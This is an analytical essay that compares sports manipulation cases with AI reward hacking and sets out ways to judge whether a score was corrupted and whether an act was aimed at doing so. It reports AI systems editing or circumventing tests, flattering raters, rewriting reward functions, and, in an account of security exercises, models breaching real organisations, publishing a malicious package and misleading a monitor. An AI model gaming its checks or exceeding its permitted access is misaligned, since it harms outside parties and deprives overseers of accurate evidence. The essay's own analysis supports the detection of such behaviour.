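In the Lamptey case, the referee's judgement was corrupt, but much of what followed was genuine. A South African player did take the penalty and score. Subtracting that goal would not have restored the match, because both teams had played on with a false score. Similarly, a few false rewards early in AI training can change how the system behaves in later episodes, even if the scorer grades those episodes correctly.

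Nobody showed that South Africa's players had anything to do with the false penalty. Similarly, a faulty grading program may give full marks to a wrong answer that a model produced in good faith. The judge therefore has to establish both that the score is false and that the contestant's own act caused it.

### Sorting cases by method and instigator

The Council of Europe's *Typology of Sports Manipulations* (2023), a guide to the Macolin Convention, sorts manipulation into three types. Type 1 is direct interference during play to bring about a predetermined outcome. Type 2 is false information about an athlete, such as a wrong date of birth. Type 3 is a forbidden change to equipment, playing surfaces, the venue or an athlete's body. The guide combines these with four kinds of instigator: people in a dominant position, people with direct authority or influence over the participants, outsiders,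 and the participants themselves.

The Trondheim suits fit Type 3 with an instigator in authority, for which the guide's example is a coach who orders a squad to make forbidden changes to its equipment. Type 1 includes both an official who wrongly disallows a goal, which makes the score false, and a player who loses a set on instruction, which does not. Type 3 includes a small motor hidden in a bicycle, which gives the rider an unfair finishing time that the clock still measures correctly.

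These groupings suit the guide's purpose of helping national authorities investigate manipulation and collect statistics, but they do not help a judge decide whether a score is accurate. The list of instigators is more useful for AI, because a false score may come from the model, an outsider who planted training data, or a developer who wanted a good result. According to the guide, investigators may not be able to identify the instigator until they know all the facts.

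### Reading the cards and arranging them

The UK Supreme Court considered a less direct kind of interference in *Ivey v Genting* (2017). In August 2012 the professional gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million playing Punto Banco at Crockfords, a London casino. Punto Banco is a form of baccarat in which people bet on which of two hands will be better. The pattern on the backs of the cards was slightly off-centre, so one long edge looked different from the other. Ivey's companion, Cheung Yin Sun, pretended to be superstitious and persuaded the dealer to turn the sevens, eights and nines, the most valuable cards, the opposite way from the rest.

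The casino's shuffling machine did not rotate the cards. When the casino reused the same packs, Ivey could see from the edge of the first card whether it was valuable, and he bet accordingly. This gave him an advantage of about 6.5 percent in a game where the casino normally has an advantage of just over 1 percent.

The casino refused to pay, and the court agreed that Ivey had cheated. It accepted that a player who merely noticed the flaw and used it might not be cheating, but Ivey "took positive steps to fix the deck". If he had rearranged the cards himself, that would clearly have been cheating, and the court saw no difference in getting an unwitting dealer to do it for him.

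A model that persuades a human operator to loosen a test has interfered with the test as much as a model that edits the file itself. The distinction between finding a flaw and creating one also applies to AI. If a model finds the answers to a test in a folder where its developers left them, its score is poor evidence of its ability, but the model has not changed the test. It would have changed the test if it had tricked another program into putting the answers there.

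*Ivey* also shows that a check of the scorer can miss earlier interference. The dealer read the cards correctly, and the winnings Ivey claimed matched them, but he had already removed the randomness the game depends on.

### When an agent has a reason to interfere

In each case, tribunals work out how an act affected the score. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to map in advance how acts could affect the score, and so find which parts of a set-up an agent could have a reason to influence.

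A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are rewards, and circles are everything else that can vary, such as the state of a room. A solid arrow means that one node may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The simplest diagram for a cleaning robot has the path

action → state of the room → reward

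with a dotted arrow into the action from the room's earlier state, because the robot looks before it acts.

An agent has an incentive to bring about a change if it can cause the change and the change would increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental goal. The agent can have an incentive to influence a node in the diagram only if a path of arrows runs from a decision, through that node, to a reward. Such a path does not prove that the agent has a reason to tamper, because an arrow only means that influence is possible.

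The simple diagram treats the reward as if it followed directly from the state of the room. In practice a program usually calculates it, and the agent may be able to change that program's settings. This adds a second path:

action → settings of the reward function → reward

The program also depends on sensors, which add a third:

action → condition of the sensor → observation → reward

Everitt and colleagues use "reward-function tampering" for interference through the settings and "input tampering" for interference through the sensor. They illustrate both with a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The developers want it to get 1 point for each diamond and lose 1 for each rock, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. The settings become correct when the agent passes the square where the user stands. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings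 itself. The highest-scoring plan is to make both rocks and diamonds worth 1 point and push everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, but the altered settings give 1 + 2 = 3.

In the version with input tampering, the agent adds fake diamonds to the reward function's input without changing the settings. This is like taping small pictures to a camera lens.

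An agent that walks around the user to avoid the correction is tampering with the settings even if it never touches them, because the developers were relying on the correction. Similarly, the anti-doping code in sport also forbids athletes to evade sample collection.

Simple learning agents do find ways to corrupt the score. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In another environment, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Standard agents learned to exploit both flaws. Because the researchers built these flaws in, the results show that agents can find them by trial and error, but not how often real training environments contain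 such flaws.

Input tampering is harder to define than changes to a setting. A camera's picture changes whenever a robot turns its head, which isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the reward function's input has left its intended range, which somebody has to decide. In one of the environments from Opryshko and colleagues, a simulated legged robot earns a false bonus by running and landing so hard that its motion sensor overloads. The robot only runs, but this pushes the sensor's reading outside the range in which it is meaningful.

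### Hold the outcome fixed

The diagrams show where an agent could have a reason to interfere. The judge can test whether interference affected a particular score by holding the real outcome fixed and asking whether the act still changes the score.

Let E stand for what really happened and M for the state of the measuring system, including the sensors, the scorer and the record. The recorded score s depends on both. A subscript 0 means "without the act" and a subscript 1 means "with the act". The total change in the score then has two parts:

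s(E₁, M₁) − s(E₀, M₀) = [s(E₁, M₀) − s(E₀, M₀)] + [s(E₁, M₁) − s(E₁, M₀)]

The first bracket is the change in the score that the act produced through real events, and the second is the change it produced by altering the measurement. If the second bracket is zero, the score still reflects what happened, though the scoring rule may be bad.

An imaginary cleaning robot is in a room with 10 grams of dust on the floor. It earns 1 point for each gram that enters its bin and loses 1 point for each gram that a ceiling camera detects on the floor at the end. A log stores the total score.

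| What the robot does | Dust left on the floor | Recorded score | Score from an untouched scorer | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 g | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cleans the room | 0 g | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cleans, then twice spills the dust and collects it again | 0 g | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Covers the camera and does not clean | 10 g | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Changes the log to 50 and does not clean | 10 g | 50 | −10 | 60 |

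The robot that spills its dust gets three times the honest score, but the difference in the last column is zero because 30 grams really did enter the bin, so this is specification gaming. Covering the camera and changing the log are measurement tampering because they raise the score without moving any dust.

The same calculation works when the robot both cleans and tampers with the camera. Suppose it collects 6 grams and then covers the camera. It scores 6, which is 16 points more than if it had done nothing. An uncovered camera would have recorded the remaining 4 grams, for a score of 6 − 4 = 2. Cleaning therefore accounts for 12 of the 16 points, and covering the camera for the other 4.

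The judge has to hold the whole course of events fixed, not just the final state. The robot that cleans once and the robot that spills and cleans again both leave a spotless floor, so if the judge compared only the floors, the second robot's extra 20 points would look like tampering. The scoring rule counts dust entering the bin, so what entered the bin is part of the outcome.

A difference in the last column does not prove wrongdoing. A tennis player who successfully challenges a line call changes the score but not where the ball landed. A coding model that is asked to repair a faulty test may change a correct program's result from fail to pass. Both changes make the score more accurate, so the judge should also ask whether the change made the score less accurate.

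The hard part is finding out what the scorer would have recorded without interference. With the robot, someone can weigh the dust or install a second camera. With software, a developer can rerun the submitted program on a clean copy of the tests, much as the anti-doping investigators compared the Moscow database with their older copy. This method doesn't work for Sun Yang's blood, because it was never tested and there is no result to compare.

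Osei (2026) tested a robot like the invented one in simulation. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A robot trained only on a sensor's count of squares that did not look dirty scored 23 out of 24 and never took any dirt to the bin. Osei then trained a second robot with penalties for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end. It also scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. Nobody could have told the two robots apart by their scores. The experiment used a single layout, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

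Whether covering dirt with rugs is specification gaming, as Osei calls it, or input tampering depends on whether the rule rewards the absence of dirt or the absence of visible dirt. Osei's label fits the code, because the scoring formula gives a point for a covered square just as it does for an empty one. But if the sensor is supposed to report dirt, using the rug is input tampering, because it changes the reading and leaves the dirt in place.

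### Where the causal path is not enough

Answers written to fit a visible test raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model has to write a program that squares any whole number, and it can see that the tests use 2, 3 and 10. It writes a program that returns 4, 9 and 100 for those inputs and 0 for everything else. The program passes the tests, and would also pass a copy that nobody had tampered with. The score is accurate if the outcome is the program's answers to these three questions, but false if the outcome is whether the program can square numbers.

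The program reaches its score by the same route as an honest program, so tracing that route cannot show us which of these descriptions is right. Specification gaming is the better label, because the developers need to test more numbers, and guarding the existing tests would not help. Similarly, an athlete who stops taking a drug early enough to test clean has broken the rule against using it, but the sample is genuine and the laboratory has analysed it correctly.

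In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a program that returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so the comparison accepted it even though it was not the right answer. GPT-5 had altered the comparison without editing a test file. Running a clean copy of the tests would not reveal this, because the object is part of the program being tested. The developers would have to make the comparison somewhere the program cannot affect it.

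Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a human rater gives an answer 6 out of 10, but would give it 7 if it opened with a compliment. Under the fixed-outcome test, this seems to be tampering with the rater's judgement, because the score rises while the substance stays the same. Yet Wang and colleagues put flattery, along with wordiness, in the mildest of their four classes of reward hacking, and put rewritten tests in the most serious. In their account, flattery arises because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, reward models learn this preference, and training amplifies it.

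Whether an act works through the referee's judgement cannot settle whether it corrupts the score, because sports allow some such acts and punish others. Baseball catchers learn to receive a pitch just outside the strike zone with a small movement of the glove that makes the umpire more likely to call a strike. Baseball regards this as a skill, and teams pay for it. A footballer who falls over without being touched is also trying to change a referee's call, and can get a yellow card for it. A club that bribes the referee risks exclusion from the competition.

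For flattery, then, the judge has to ask what the rater's score was meant to measure. A compliment is part of what developers are measuring if they want to know how much people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but it exploits a known weakness of human raters if they want to know whether the chatbot's medical advice is correct. Even that is closer to gaming, because the developers chose to rely on people's approval and the rater read exactly what the model wrote. A false statement that the answer has passed an independent check goes further, because the rater then relies on invented evidence.

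The milder and the more serious conduct may be linked. In Denison and colleagues' experiment, training that began with flattery led models to rewrite their own reward functions in a small share of trials. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence from this and one related study as weak.

Tracing the path to the score helps least when the scorer is part of the environment the agent acts in. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run new code inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly, while pressing only the buttons every player may press and never leaving the game. One could call this either an unusually good move or an attack on the scorer.

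According to Everitt and colleagues, such a case can't be decided from the usual mathematical description of a learning problem, because that description consists only of states, actions and rewards. In their grid world, the squares that change the settings are ordinary squares until someone designates them as part of the reward function. The fixed-outcome test has the same limitation, because it needs an outcome separate from the score, and in a computer game both are numbers in the same memory.

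Developers can remove much of the doubt by stating before a run which files, memory and people belong to the scorer and which of them the system may influence. People who compete to finish Super Mario games fastest have done something similar by ranking runs that use the code-running bug separately from runs that do not, so a player can use it openly without cheating.

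## Infer what the act was aimed at

A coding model that botches an honest attempt to fix a test can produce the same false score, by the same causal path, as one that edits the test to hide a failure. To tell the two apart, a judge has to work out what each model was trying to do.

### Three things "intent" can mean

A competitor can intend an act, intend it to alter the contest, and intend to gain from the change, but these intentions don't always go together. The skier Alain Baxter meant to use his nasal inhaler but sought no advantage from it. When CAS overturned Vanessa Vanakorn's ban, it accepted that someone had asked other competitors to ski slowly, but not that the request was part of a plan to manipulate results.

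The Macolin Convention requires all three kinds of intent. Paragraph 54 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report says an intentional act must be deliberately aimed at improperly influencing the course or result of a competition, so it isn't enough that a defender meant to make a tackle. Paragraph 52 adds the purpose of obtaining an undue advantage. Under paragraph 55, that advantage can be a bribe, a winning bet or just the "glory" of winning, and it can go to someone else, so the convention covers a player who gets a yellow card to help a cousin win a bet. Under paragraph 51, the act must be aimed at altering the competition but doesn't have to succeed. Whether the influence is "improper" depends on the rules, not on anyone's state of mind (paragraph 53). Terry Sealey had all three kinds of intent when he scored an own goal while playing for Barbados, but he broke no rule.

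Other codes require less. Salman Butt was guilty under the cricket code whether or not he received money for the no-balls. English football's Rule E5.1 forbids players to seek to influence any aspect of a match "for an improper purpose", so whether a foul breaks the rule can depend on the player's reason for it. In 2019 Real Madrid's captain, Sergio Ramos, got a yellow card late in a Champions League match against Ajax, apparently so that he would serve a suspension in the next match rather than in a later, harder one. UEFA added a match to his ban for getting the card on purpose. If Ramos had committed the same foul for a gambler, it would have been spot-fixing.

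### Intention, recklessness and incompetence

Football's laws grade tackles by how much care the player took. A player who tackles carelessly, without paying enough attention, gets no card. One who tackles recklessly, disregarding the danger to an opponent, gets a yellow card, despite usually wanting neither the injury nor the card.

The same grades apply more widely. People intend a result if they act to bring it about. They are reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. Incompetent people try to do the task properly and fail.

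Codes differ in how broadly they define intention. The World Anti-Doping Code counts a violation as intentional if the athlete knew of a significant risk of breaking the rules and "manifestly disregarded" it, which most people would call recklessness. A judge therefore has to check what "intentional" means in the applicable rule before deciding whether the evidence shows it.

### A fixed match and a goalkeeper

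Athlone Town lost 3–1 to Longford Town in Ireland's second division on 29 April 2017. UEFA's betting monitors reported "clear and overwhelming betting evidence" of corruption, according to Football Legal's *CAS 2018/A/6075 Igor Labuts v. Football Association of Ireland* (2020). The Irish association banned Athlone's goalkeeper, Igor Labuts, for a year because it concluded that he had deliberately failed to stop two of the goals.

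CAS was comfortably satisfied that someone had fixed the match, but not that Labuts had taken part. Three experts studied his mistakes and could not agree whether they were deliberate or came from tiredness and a lack of ability. He had made a save in the 87th minute. Poor play by two central defenders had also contributed to one of the goals, and nobody produced evidence of irregularities in his finances.

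The save is weak evidence of innocence, because a goalkeeper involved in a fix would want to look normal. The defenders matter more, since betting data can show that somebody arranged a result but not which of several possible players did it. In Joseph Lamptey's case the data pointed to him because he was the referee, and only the referee could award the penalty.

Kevin Sammut, a Maltese player, made an error that led to a goal in a 4–0 defeat by Norway. CAS found that he was involved in fixing the match, but held that the error did not prove he had meant to let a goal in. It cut his life ban to ten years.

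### Four yellow cards

The Football Association (FA), which governs English football, charged the West Ham midfielder Lucas Paquetá with deliberately getting yellow cards in four Premier League matches between November 2022 and August 2023. *Decision and Written Reasons of the Independent Regulatory Commission* sets out the FA's account, in which 253 people bet a total of almost £47,000 on him to get a card in one or more of these matches and made about £167,000. The FA linked 27 of them to Paquetá, directly or indirectly. Some bettors had opened new accounts or staked far more than usual.

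The FA had no confession and no message about betting between Paquetá and any bettor. In earlier football cases, investigators had found such messages on phones. The commission therefore had to decide whether spot-fixing was more likely than any innocent explanation.

The commission assessed Paquetá's play without reference to the bets. The FA's analysts had graded all four matches as strongly suspicious, but their witness conceded that the third would probably not have seemed suspicious without the betting alerts. The commission concluded that confirmation bias had affected the analysis. Paquetá tackled often and had been booked in about one match in four throughout his career. In the disputed matches, he got his cards while challenging for the ball, when he couldn't control what his opponent or the referee would do. A player who wanted a card could have kicked the ball away or argued.

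The FA's witness replied that a player who wanted a card could hide the attempt in an ordinary foul. That is true, but it shows only that normal play is compatible with guilt. The FA also needed evidence that was more likely if Paquetá was guilty than if he was innocent.

An analyst for the defence used Paquetá's fouls to estimate that he should have received 6.55 cards in the 2022–23 league season. He received five, three of them in disputed matches. If he had got those three deliberately, on top of his usual number, his total should have been unusually high. Without them, he would have had only two. The commission found this argument compelling, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks. If cards come independently, a player with an expected total of 6.55 will get two or fewer in about one season in 25. The FA's witness also pointed to another season in which Paquetá had finished well below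 his expected number.

The fourth match was a bigger problem for the FA. Paquetá had asked his manager, David Moyes, to leave him out because he was close to joining Manchester City. Moyes picked him but said he would try to take him off early. Paquetá avoided trouble for about 20 minutes near the end, when a player who wanted a card would have been running out of time, and got his only in the 93rd minute. The commission reasoned that he was evidently not seeking a card in this match, yet people had placed suspicious bets on it. Something else must have prompted those bets, and it could also have prompted the bets on the other matches.

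The commission thought it more likely that people in Brazil had been passing around "hot tips". The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) quotes its view that "it simply makes no sense" for a rich and generous man to help relatives win modest sums in this way. The commission dismissed all four charges, and the FA announced that it would not appeal (*Update on Lucas Paqueta case published*, 2025). Paquetá received a reprimand and a warning for refusing to answer investigators' questions. The commission did not treat his silence as a sign of guilt, because he had followed his lawyers' advice.

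The four correct tips could still have been luck, even though a player with a one-in-four chance of a card in each match would have only a 1 in 256 chance of being carded in all four. Investigators identified these matches through the betting, and the FA estimated that its data covered only 32 percent of the Brazilian market, so they may have missed many tips that lost. The agent at Lord's, by contrast, had told a reporter beforehand which deliveries to watch.

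AI developers can likewise assess a model's conduct separately from the evidence that raised suspicion. Someone who knows that a score is suspiciously high is likely to read every odd line of code as cheating, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the score can first judge whether the code looks like an ordinary attempt at the task and compare it with what the model usually writes.

### Formal definitions for artificial agents

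Tribunals often ask what a competitor would have done if there had been nothing to gain. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses that question mathematically. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to causal models like those of Everitt and colleagues and applies it to reinforcement learning agents and language models.

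Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted otherwise had the act not produced that effect. Let U(a) be the value the agent expects from the act it chose, and U(b) the value it expects from an alternative. Let U(b | X) be the value of the alternative if the effect X were going to happen anyway. The agent did *a* in order to bring about X if

U(a) > U(b) and U(b | X) ≥ U(a).

In other words, the agent prefers *a*, but loses its reason to prefer it once X is guaranteed. The full definitions add conditions, such as excluding from X any effects that play no part in the choice.

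Suppose a passed test is worth 10 points to a coding model and the effort of editing the test subtracts 1. Honest work has a 30 percent chance of passing, so it is worth 3 points, while editing is worth 9. If the test were going to pass anyway, honest work would be worth 10 points and the model would have no reason to edit, so the edit is aimed at passing. The edit also makes a log file longer. If the log were going to be longer anyway, the model would still edit, because honest work would still be worth only 3 points, so the longer log is a side effect.

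The simple version of this test fails when an agent has two reasons for an act and either would be enough. Suppose two gamblers each promise a bowler money worth 5 points for the same no-ball, and bowling it loses the bowler 1 point. The no-ball is worth 9 points and a legal delivery nothing. If the first gambler were going to pay anyway, a legal delivery would be worth 5 points, still less than 9, so the bowler appears not to have intended to earn that payment. The same is true of the second payment. The formal definitions solve this by holding effects fixed in groups. If both gamblers were going to pay anyway, a legal delivery would be worth 10 points, more than the no-ball's 9, so the bowler intended to earn both payments.

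These calculations assume that someone knows what the agent values. Nobody can look that up for a language model, so developers have to infer it from how the model behaves when they change the situation.

### Changing whether the tests count

Suppose developers give a model the same task 200 times. In 100 runs, chosen at random, they tell it that the tests count towards its score, and in the other 100 they tell it that the tests are only for information. The model edits the tests in 30 of the runs where it is told they count and in 2 of the others.

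If telling the model that the tests counted made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million experiments. About 2 of the 100 runs in which the tests counted would have included an edit anyway, so at least 28 of the 30 edits happened because the tests counted. The developers can't tell which 28, but an edited run picked at random has about a 93 percent chance of being one of them.

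This is good evidence that the edits were related to the score, but not yet that the model was trying to cheat. A model that knows the tests count may check them more carefully, find more mistakes and repair them. The developers should look at what the edits do. They could also add a third set of runs in which the model is told, truthfully, that the tests count but the score comes from a protected copy. If the edits fall to about 2 in 100, the model was editing to pass. If they stay near 30 in 100, something else explains them.

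Equal rates would not clear the model either. If it edited the tests in 30 runs of each kind, it might be repeating a habit from training that rewarded such edits, or it might be treating the uncounted tests as though they could still count.

### Seeking reward or finding an unintended solution

A model that edits tests to pass them may be trying to finish the task, please the user or get a reward. On his website, turntrout, the AI researcher Alex Turner separates two kinds of behaviour that people call reward hacking. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise its numerical reward as an end in itself, for example by overwriting the reward function. In what he calls specification gaming, the system finds an unintended way to produce a highly rewarded output, such as writing the expected answers into a program. He argues that nearly all the reward hacking researchers have observed is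 specification gaming.

His reason is that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. The trained system doesn't have to care about reward, just as people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner therefore rejects the claim, which he attributes to Yoshua Bengio among others, that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it.

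Turner also cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The model rarely took this route to reward, but the result is weaker evidence about its motive, because a reward-seeking model could also do the task in whatever way scores best. Turner says that nobody can yet test reliably for that kind of reward-seeking.

He proposes identifying a clear case of a reward optimizer by offering the system a choice between more reward with the task undone and a finished task with no extra reward. A reward optimizer reliably takes the first. For a public prediction, he required that the system choose the extra reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, without anyone having trained or told it to maximise reward, and that it also try to influence the reward signal itself.

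A coding model could face a similar choice between a broken program recorded as passing and a working program recorded as failing. Choosing the broken one would be strong evidence that the model was aiming for the recorded result. It would not prove that the model wanted reward, because the model might have been trying to please a user who looks only at the test results.

Turner's distinction differs from the one between specification gaming and measurement tampering. A model may overwrite a test just to finish a difficult task, which corrupts the score even if the model isn't pursuing reward. A model that does pursue reward may still work honestly as long as honest work earns the most reward.

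### Reckless but not concealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. In these exercises, the model has to find text hidden on a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, largely because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation.

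In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and reported a fourth incident. It now found that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. The degree of fault varied by model.

| Model | How it described its targets | What affected its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Signs that the internet was real did not stop it, but an explicit statement did |
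| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | It stopped after recognising a real company, but did so in only 5.5 percent of reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission mostly stopped it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work |

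Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent.

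Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

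This experiment tests for recklessness by changing how obvious the danger is and checking whether the model becomes more careful. To test for intention, developers instead change whether an act is rewarded, as in the example of the edited tests. Mythos 5 meant to publish the package and collect login details, but there is no sign that it aimed to harm outsiders. Its aim was to get the hidden text, and it was willing to risk harming them to do so.

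Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness, which suits such cases better than their definition of intention. It depends on how much the agent thought another act would reduce the chance of harm, and on what the agent would have had to give up to take that act. If a model estimates a 10 percent chance of hitting a real company and could bring it to zero by stopping, the reduction is 0.1, and the blame is lower still if stopping would mean giving up a lot. A model that has fully convinced itself that nothing is real would escape blame entirely. A judge can avoid this by using the beliefs a careful agent would have had on the same evidence.

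Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise network. In reruns, the model took some action against the company's system about 69 percent of the time. That fell to about 23 percent with a notice that access was not permitted, and in most of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. It fell to zero with a more forceful note from the operator. Anthropic calls the conduct reckless, but "negligent" may fit better, because the model had not checked whether it had permission but generally obeyed a prohibition when it saw one.

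The lack of concealment counts in the models' favour, since people who know they are doing wrong often hide it. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when Anthropic said they would be private, and in 13 percent otherwise. Its reasoning also led an automated monitor to conclude that the whole environment was simulated. Anthropic was judging its own models and has asked the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently.

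### Written reasoning and later answers

A model's written reasoning is often the closest equivalent to a match-fixer's phone messages. It is strong evidence when the model writes down a plan to make a failing test pass by editing the test, and then does so. A stated belief is weaker evidence, as Anthropic found when it had to retract a statement it made in July.

Even a sentence that mentions reward can be ambiguous. Turner gives the example of a model that writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X." The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. It may also be aiming at reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

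Investigators can also question a model afterwards. Anthropic did this by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, adding a question and generating an answer. The model can read the transcript but may know no more about its earlier reasons than any other reader, and the wording of the question can change the answer. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system. When the next question asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. This shows that it could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but not that it had recognised it during the attack. A model may also condemn conduct it engages in, as METR found when it questioned OpenAI's o3 about cheating.

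Denials are no more reliable. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56 percent of these cases, the model took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent.

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But reruns under changed conditions are usually better evidence of what an act was aimed at, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. A rerun can still mislead if the edited transcript doesn't match the original situation closely enough. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but such tools can produce false explanations.

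### Is intent meaningless for a model?

Someone could object that a language model can't aim at anything because it is a large calculation that produces text. Anthropic's experiments give this objection some support. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when given immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when given three steps earlier. A person who could be stopped so easily would hardly seem to have a settled intention.

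The formal definitions describe how an agent's choices depend on the effects of its acts, so they don't require a conscious mind. Developers can use that dependence to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose two models edit tests equally often, one out of habit and the other to pass. If the developers lock the test files, the first will probably fail to edit them, while the second will look for another way to pass, such as using an object that counts as equal to any text, as GPT-5 did.

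Courts also decide what companies intended, although a company has no mind of its own. But they usually do this by determining what its directors or employees intended, and a model has no people inside it whose intentions could be treated as its own.

The objection is more convincing for simple agents. If CoastRunners stopped awarding points for targets, the trained boat would probably go on circling until someone retrained it. Training favoured circling because it scored points, but that doesn't mean the boat circled in order to score them.

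It is also right that a model can edit tests in order to pass, in the sense of the formal definitions, without deserving punishment. Developers who want to know whether locking the test files will work need to know what the model was aiming at, but not whether it is guilty.

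## Decide whether failure excuses and how sure to be

If locked files stop a model from editing its tests, the score stays accurate. Someone still has to decide whether the failed attempt matters and how strong the evidence of an attempt must be.

### Offers that other players refused

In 2011 tennis's governing bodies banned the Austrian player Daniel Köllerer for life, alleging that he had approached other players on five occasions in 2009 and 2010 to try to fix matches (UPI 2012). The other players refused, but CAS still upheld the ban in March 2012, according to tennis's integrity agency, ITIA (2012). His failure did reduce the penalty, because CAS lifted a $100,000 fine on the ground that he had not profited.

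The lawyers Giulio Palermo and Bryce Williams review such cases in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Bulletin 2018/2*. The Köllerer panel held that an attempt breaks tennis's rules whether or not it succeeds. The Macolin Convention's "aimed at" wording takes the same approach. This is sensible, since Köllerer's offers failed only because other players were honest, and he deserves no credit for that.

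A rule that required an effect would also be hard to enforce. In one Turkish case, a club offered Eskişehirspor's players bonuses for beating the club's own rival. The players presumably wanted to win anyway, so showing what the bonuses changed would have been very hard. CAS still found a breach because the offer was clearly aimed at influencing the match.

Some rules do require the accuser to prove that the misconduct had an effect. After investigators implicated many clubs in fixing during Turkey's 2010–11 season, the Turkish federation kept relegation as the penalty for clubs that had "effectively" influenced a match and dropped it for clubs that had only tried. It made the change because so many clubs were facing relegation, which is a poor reason to treat attempts more leniently. One could instead defend the change by arguing that only a successful fix distorts the league table.

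### A code of doubtful value

In bridge, partners may tell each other about their cards only through their bids and the cards they play. Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes played for Monaco at the 2014 European championships. A Dutch amateur, Maaijke Mevius, studied videos of their matches and noticed that they sometimes placed the first card of a hand upright and sometimes sideways. She suspected that an upright card meant the player also held an ace, king or queen in that suit. The European Bridge League banned both players for five years, but CAS overturned the decision by a majority.

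The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2016/A/4783 Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) divides the offence into two elements. The partners must arrange a forbidden method of communication and use it to exchange information. They don't have to win or gain anything by it. Even so, the majority considered whether the alleged code was useful, and could not find "a patent advantage" in a code with so many contradictions.

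At least 15 cards lay diagonally, and the league itself counted eight of 112 that gave the wrong signal. The players' experts said that the partner would have learned nothing new from the code in 40 hands, and that the players acted against it in nine. The league's witness called the code "amazingly useful" but had reviewed at most ten hands.

The majority treated the lack of advantage as evidence against the code's existence. This is a fair inference because experts are unlikely to adopt a signal that misleads their partner. But a pair can still use a bad code, and can give false signals by mistake or to avoid detection.

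The statistics were the league's strongest evidence. One of its experts calculated the odds of so close a match occurring by chance as 1 in 675 quintillion. The majority objected that a later calculation had left out 35 of 104 cards because they were not clearly upright or sideways, since leaving out cards that don't fit makes any code appear to match better.

That objection is right, but chance still probably doesn't explain the fit. If all 15 diagonal cards count as failures, along with the eight wrong signals, the code still fits 89 of 112 cards. If the players had placed their cards without regard to what they held, about 52 percent would have fitted, and 89 or more would have fitted only about once in a billion tries. Mevius found the pattern in some of the same matches, which weakens the result. But even if she had in effect tried a million codes, the chance that any would fit this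 well by luck is at most about 1 in 1,000.

But the league had charged the players with using one specific code, and its experts conceded that they might know only part of that code. The majority said its decision did not mean the players were innocent.

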